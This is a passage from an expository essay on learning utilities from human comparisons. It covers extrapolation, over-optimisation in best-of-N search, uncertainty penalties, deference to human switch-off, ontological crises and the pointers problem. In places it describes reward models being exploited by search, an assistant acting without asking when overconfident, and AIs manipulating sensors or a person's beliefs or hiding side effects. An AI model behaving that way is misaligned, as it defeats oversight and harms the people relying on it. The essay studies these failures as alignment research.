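The paper's DPO results have a simpler explanation. Dong and colleagues kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. Averaging can cancel some of the errors in those rewards, so finer groups can easily do worse.

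Overfitting doesn't explain these results if the scores were fitted and evaluated on the same win rates, as the description suggests, because overfitting lowers the loss on the data used for fitting and raises it on new data. It is still the usual reason a richer model predicts worse, and a good reason to limit an encoding when comparisons are scarce.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training the encoding and the reward together won't find the best level of detail. In their model, each round makes high-reward responses more common in the next round's data. This process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. In a synthetic test over ten rounds, the total excess loss increased. The argument is relevant to developers who repeatedly collect new comparisons of a chatbot's answers after training it on the reward. It doesn't apply to training once on a fixed data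 set, because that doesn't change which responses appear.

### What to do about a cycle

The split into two losses is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the excess loss is agreement cost, describing the outcomes in more detail is unlikely to help, and the right remedy depends on what causes the cycle.

The cycle in Dong and colleagues' example could come from three equally large groups with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Exactly 2/3 of people would then prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each person's preferences are consistent, and a separate utility for each group would fit all their choices. The data lack information about the person who chose, which is a form of the hidden context discussed earlier.

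If a single person reliably makes cyclic choices, as Maurice does, knowing who chose doesn't help, and the description of an outcome has to include something about the alternative. Labelling each response with the alternative it was compared with would fit the 2/3 cycle perfectly, because every pair would have its own free difference in utility, but it would bring back the emptiness problem. A shared feature such as "staying home would look cowardly" avoids this problem if it applies to many choices. We could test that feature by offering Maurice a different frightening trip and checking whether he again refuses to stay home.

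## What does the encoding say about outcomes unlike any that were compared?

After one comparison of mushroom risotto at (1, 0) with stew at (0, 1), the weights in the running example were (0.5, −0.5). A dish at (10, 0), ten times as risotto-like as the mushroom risotto, therefore gets a utility of 5. It's hard to imagine such a dish, but the model predicts a 99% chance that the person would choose it over mushroom risotto.

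### Four kinds of extrapolation

Other models make different predictions about the strange dish. The table shows results from a Gaussian process with each encoding, for the person who rated mushroom risotto 1 and stew −1. The last column is the probability that the strange dish has a higher utility than mushroom risotto.

| Model | Predicted utility of the dish | Standard deviation | Better than mushroom risotto |
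|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 1 | 23% |
| Linear on the embedding | 8 | 4.5 | 96% |
| Radial kernel, ℓ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 26% |

For a dish unlike any that were compared, the one-hot model and the radial kernel both predict the prior average, with all the prior uncertainty. The linear model's uncertainty about the exact utility grows as the dish gets more extreme, but its prediction grows at the same rate, so it gives (2, 0) and (1000, 0) each a 96% chance of being better than mushroom risotto.

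Many embeddings scale every vector to length 1, which rules out such points. An outcome can then be unfamiliar only if its vector points in a new direction. Suppose we add a third feature for fish, which none of the compared dinners contained. Its weight stays at its starting value of 0, so a linear utility predicts that fish makes no difference. Similarly, a one-hot table leaves the utility of a new dinner at its starting value.

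The prediction of a neural network depends on details of training that the comparisons don't determine. Here are three small networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, z):

1. 0.5 max(0, x₁) − 0.5 max(0, x₂)
2. the first network minus 0.5 max(0, x₁ − 1)
3. the first network minus max(0, x₁ − 1)

They agree on every dish whose risotto feature is at most 1, but they give the dish at (10, 0) utilities of 5, 0.5 and −4. The starting weights, the penalty and the number of training steps determine which one a developer gets. Because such a network has finitely many bends, its utility follows a straight line far enough out in any direction. With units that level off, such as tanh, the utility levels off too.

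### Searching for the highest utility

A wrong prediction about a dish unlike any that were compared does no harm if nobody acts on it. But a system that searches for the outcome with the highest learned utility will tend to find outcomes whose utility it overestimates.

Suppose that 99% of candidate dishes are familiar. Their true utilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model estimates them exactly. The other 1% are unfamiliar, worth −1 each, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5. Among ten candidates, the one with the highest estimate is usually familiar and worth about 1.5. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten are unfamiliar, and the most overestimated of these typically has an estimate of 6.7, compared with 3.2 for the best familiar dish. The search then picks an unfamiliar dish, worth −1, about nine times in ten. If the errors were normally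 distributed and equally large for every dish, the chosen dish would still be worth less than its estimate, but searching more candidates would not make the choice worse.

A one-hot table is safe from this particular failure. Every unseen outcome keeps its default utility, so the search never picks one as long as some compared outcome scores higher. The cost is that the search can't discover anything new. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much this costs in a model where the rewards of different answers are independent. They prove that the average gain over the original language model is at most

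σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. K measures how far the search moves the distribution of answers from the original model's. When the system picks the best of N answers, K is conventionally calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 for N = 512. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only those can have an estimate above the average. With σ = 1, p = 1 and no limit on K, the bound is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

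Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, which stood in for the true utility. On new prompts, the best gain at any N grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The experiment therefore shows steeply diminishing returns but hardly distinguishes the predicted curve from log M.

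The theory also doesn't describe these reward models, because it assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent. All the test answers were new, so if rewards had been independent, nothing learned from the training answers would have helped. The gains came from features that the old and new answers share. The best N was also chosen using the true reward, which a developer with only the learned reward can't do.

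### A measured decline, and a penalty that reduces it

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how searching over too many answers can lower accuracy. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of unfamiliar answers:

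cautious score = learned reward − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's hidden representations of ordinary answers. The network does this well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512.

| Questions | Reward alone (%) | Reward minus penalty (%) | Penalty alone (%) |
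|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K answers. On the two harder sets, the best method was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a bad reward model rather than from using a good one carefully. Typical answers also tend to follow the required format, which the reward model's scores often didn't reflect, and this may account for part of the gain.

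The encoding matters here too. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network to measure unfamiliarity, instead of the reward model's own representations, the best accuracy with 512 candidates was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% in the matching test of their method. A larger predictor reproduced the representations more accurately but was worse at detecting unusual answers, because it reproduced their representations as well.

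The rise and fall in accuracy fits a more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective brings about a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The proof doesn't determine the right amount for a particular learned utility.

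### How much caution, and about what?

If two options have almost the same estimated utility but one estimate is much less certain, the option with the more certain estimate is the safer choice, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out. A system that maximises estimated utility alone ignores this difference in certainty.

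Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general rule for caution. They imagine an adversary who can make the rewards worse than the model believes, but pays more the further it departs from those beliefs. The resulting cautious reward is

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average is over the possible rewards r, and a smaller β means more caution. If r is normally distributed, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

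Suppose that eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4. With β = 1, the cautious reward is 0.43, and as β approaches 0 it falls to the lowest score, −1. The variance formula is only an approximation, since these scores aren't normally distributed. With β = 0.25 it gives −1.48, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because a few models give too little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

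The form of the uncertainty penalty can determine whether it stops the search from moving toward ever more extreme dishes. In the linear model from the first table, the dish at (t, 0) has a mean of 0.8t and a standard deviation of 0.45t. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.35t, which keeps rising with t, so the search still moves toward the extremes. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.8t − 0.2t², which is highest at t = 2.

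Caution also requires uncertainty to be high where the model is wrong. Formenti and colleagues tested this with five preference models trained on separate sets of prompts, using a language model's judgements as the correct answers. The models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but the most disputed tenth contained only about a sixth of all the errors, so a system that was careful only there would miss the rest.

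Models that share a misleading feature can all make the same error. In the earlier example where every preferred answer was both correct and longer, weights that start at 0 always end up in the ratio 1 to 2. Every model in an ensemble trained this way would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Starting each model from different random weights would help, because the comparisons don't constrain the weights in one direction, and the models would keep their initial differences along it.

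A search for disagreement can also find comparisons for people to label. Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write answers that the five preference models agree about, and a second to write alternatives that make them disagree. The share of comparisons that passed a fixed threshold for disagreement rose from 10.0% to 33.7%. The study doesn't test whether labels for these comparisons would make the preference models more reliable.

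### Declining to rank

A system can leave the decision to the person instead of lowering a doubtful score. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, an assistant can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the proposal or switches the assistant off.

Suppose the assistant expects its proposal to be 1 unit better than doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Deferring to someone who always recognises the better option is worth 1.40, because that person blocks the proposal whenever it would do harm. If the person judges wrongly one time in five, deferring is worth 1.04, which is still slightly better than acting. But an assistant that treated its estimate of 1 as certain would value deferring to this person at 0.8, and would act without asking. (Benavoli and colleagues' own models make mistakes more likely when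 the options are close in utility.)

People sometimes can't rank two outcomes. Benavoli and colleagues represent this by giving one person several utilities. The person rules out an option only if another is better on all of them. In their example with two utilities, the first option scores (9.47, 3.05), the second (9.10, 8.88) and the third (7.25, 1.79). The person chooses the first over the third because it scores higher on both utilities, but can't choose between the first and the second because each scores higher on one.

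If a survey forces a choice, the person may pick the first option one day and the second another. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the person then looks irrational to the assistant. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the mixed answers would be evidence that the two options are about equally good. We could test this by improving the second option to (9.20, 8.98). If the two had been equally good, the person should now prefer the second, but someone who finds them incomparable still can't choose. When the simulated person could keep more than one option, 100 choices were enough for a Gaussian process to recover the shape of both utilities.

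There is a strong argument for letting people abstain, since a forced answer discards the difference between "equally good" and "can't compare". It is harder to choose a rule for when the system should abstain. Suppose it ranks two outcomes only when the model gives at least a 95% probability that one is better. In the first table, the system would then abstain between the strange dish and mushroom risotto if it used the one-hot model or the radial kernel, but would rank the strange dish first if it used the linear model. Asking the person works only if they can judge the outcome, which is least likely when nobody has experienced it.

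### Outcomes that nobody can list

Kirchner's post notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof shows how to construct a utility function, but the first step is to write down every elementary outcome. Nobody can do this. People would leave out outcomes that seem too good to be true or too weird to imagine, and one of those might be the best available.

Kirchner addressed this with the small set of basic outcomes described in the first section, calling it a basis for the space of possibilities. Natural language is probably too imprecise to supply a basis, so Kirchner proposed an embedding of a formal or programming language. Kirchner also wrote that a basis always exists.

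That guarantee applies to vector spaces, and a commenter questioned whether the possibilities form one. Lotteries do have a linear structure, but their basis is the complete list of outcomes, so using it saves no work. The general proof that an infinite-dimensional space has a basis doesn't construct one.

An embedding with 1,000 coordinates has a basis of 1,000 outcomes, and their utilities determine a linear utility function everywhere, but small errors in those utilities can become large errors for other outcomes. Mushroom risotto (A) and beef risotto (B) form a basis for the dinner space, in which stew is 1.67B − 1.33A. If our estimate of each risotto's utility has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error is 0.43 for stew and 2 for the dish at (10, 0). All of this assumes that utility is linear in the embedding, which was the main objection to Kirchner's idea in the first section.

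The commenter suggested instead collecting comparisons for a random subset of outcomes and training a neural network to predict the rest. This doesn't require a linear structure, but the sample can only include outcomes that people have thought of. The network therefore has to extrapolate to all the others, which are the outcomes Kirchner was worried about missing.

### When the old coordinates stop referring

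De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens when a system replaces its description of the world with a better one. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may have no well-defined atoms, which would leave the old utility function without inputs.

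One possible solution is to define utility over the system's sensor readings, which can still be used when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want the world itself to change, and a reading is only a proxy that the system might manipulate.

De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one, then taking the expected value of the old utility. A second map translates in the other direction, and the two maps are chosen together so that each model can simulate the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly.

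In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best translation found in ten runs matches the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as we would hope.

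The translation is an embedding of the new outcomes. Each new cell becomes a vector with one coordinate per old cell, and the middle one is about (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the middle cell would have a utility of about 0.5. A coin toss between the old second and third cells would have the same utility, but here there is no uncertainty about where the agent is. Treating the middle cell as a lottery assigns it a utility without settling what the old goal means in a longer corridor.

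The example is also easy because the goal is visible to the agent's sensors. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, can't handle large models, and doesn't cover a change of sensors.

### Values that depend on hidden variables

People have the same problem with their own descriptions of the world. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value latent variables in their world models, things they infer rather than observe. For instance, they want other people to be happy, not merely to look happy.

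Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but only a few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person ranks those few worlds low and doesn't notice the genocide in the others, so the AI learns to avoid visible signs of genocide rather than genocide itself. An embedding computed from the pictures would give two worlds the same vector if they looked the same. A one-hot encoding would give them different vectors, but the AI would still learn from the person's mistaken ranking.

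Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly doesn't solve this, because they would have to predict the consequences. Even if they predicted perfectly, their choices would show nothing about how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

Some latent variables in a person's model of the world may correspond to nothing real. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but in a better model the happiness of ghosts may be undefined. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, such a variable corresponds to.

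In the comments, one reader argued that an advanced AI would understand what people mean by their words and could find the right variables that way. Wentworth answered that the AI must also act on that meaning. An AI trained to make someone press a button might understand a request for a fusion generator perfectly and still deliver a design with side effects the person won't notice until after pressing it. The reader considered this a separate problem of motivation, which seems right. But another commenter doubted that the AI would understand the request, because its concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety features that a person takes for granted.

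In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) thinks the ghost example needs more detail. If someone's beliefs already determine what they would value on learning that there are no ghosts, an AI could learn that too. The hard case is someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts, and who wouldn't trust their own first reaction to the news. They might keep values such as honesty and family duty without the ghosts to explain them, or they might drop those values too. They need help thinking it through, which translating their current values can't provide.

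Depression is a more ordinary example. The health questionnaire discussed earlier gives "anxiety or depression" its own coordinate, but many psychologists think depression is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of those problems might have no single variable to put in that coordinate. Demski objects to using the closest translation, since it may still be poor. The standard should instead be whether, by the person's own standards, the AI's estimate tracks the truth about depression. People already trust a good psychiatrist's judgement over their own in this way. Agreement with the person's own estimate is not enough, because the AI could achieve it by convincing them that they were cured.

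Wentworth is more optimistic about a general method of translation, provided it can indicate when a variable has no counterpart. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a latent variable is guaranteed to translate between two models. In the exact case with two observations, either observation alone must be enough to determine the variable, and once the variable is known, neither observation may give further information about the other. For example, the type of dish in two photographs of the same dinner might qualify if each photograph shows whether it is a risotto or a stew and the photographs have nothing else in common. Most interesting cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. The guarantee also covers only variables that can be recovered from observations in this way, and some things people value may not be.
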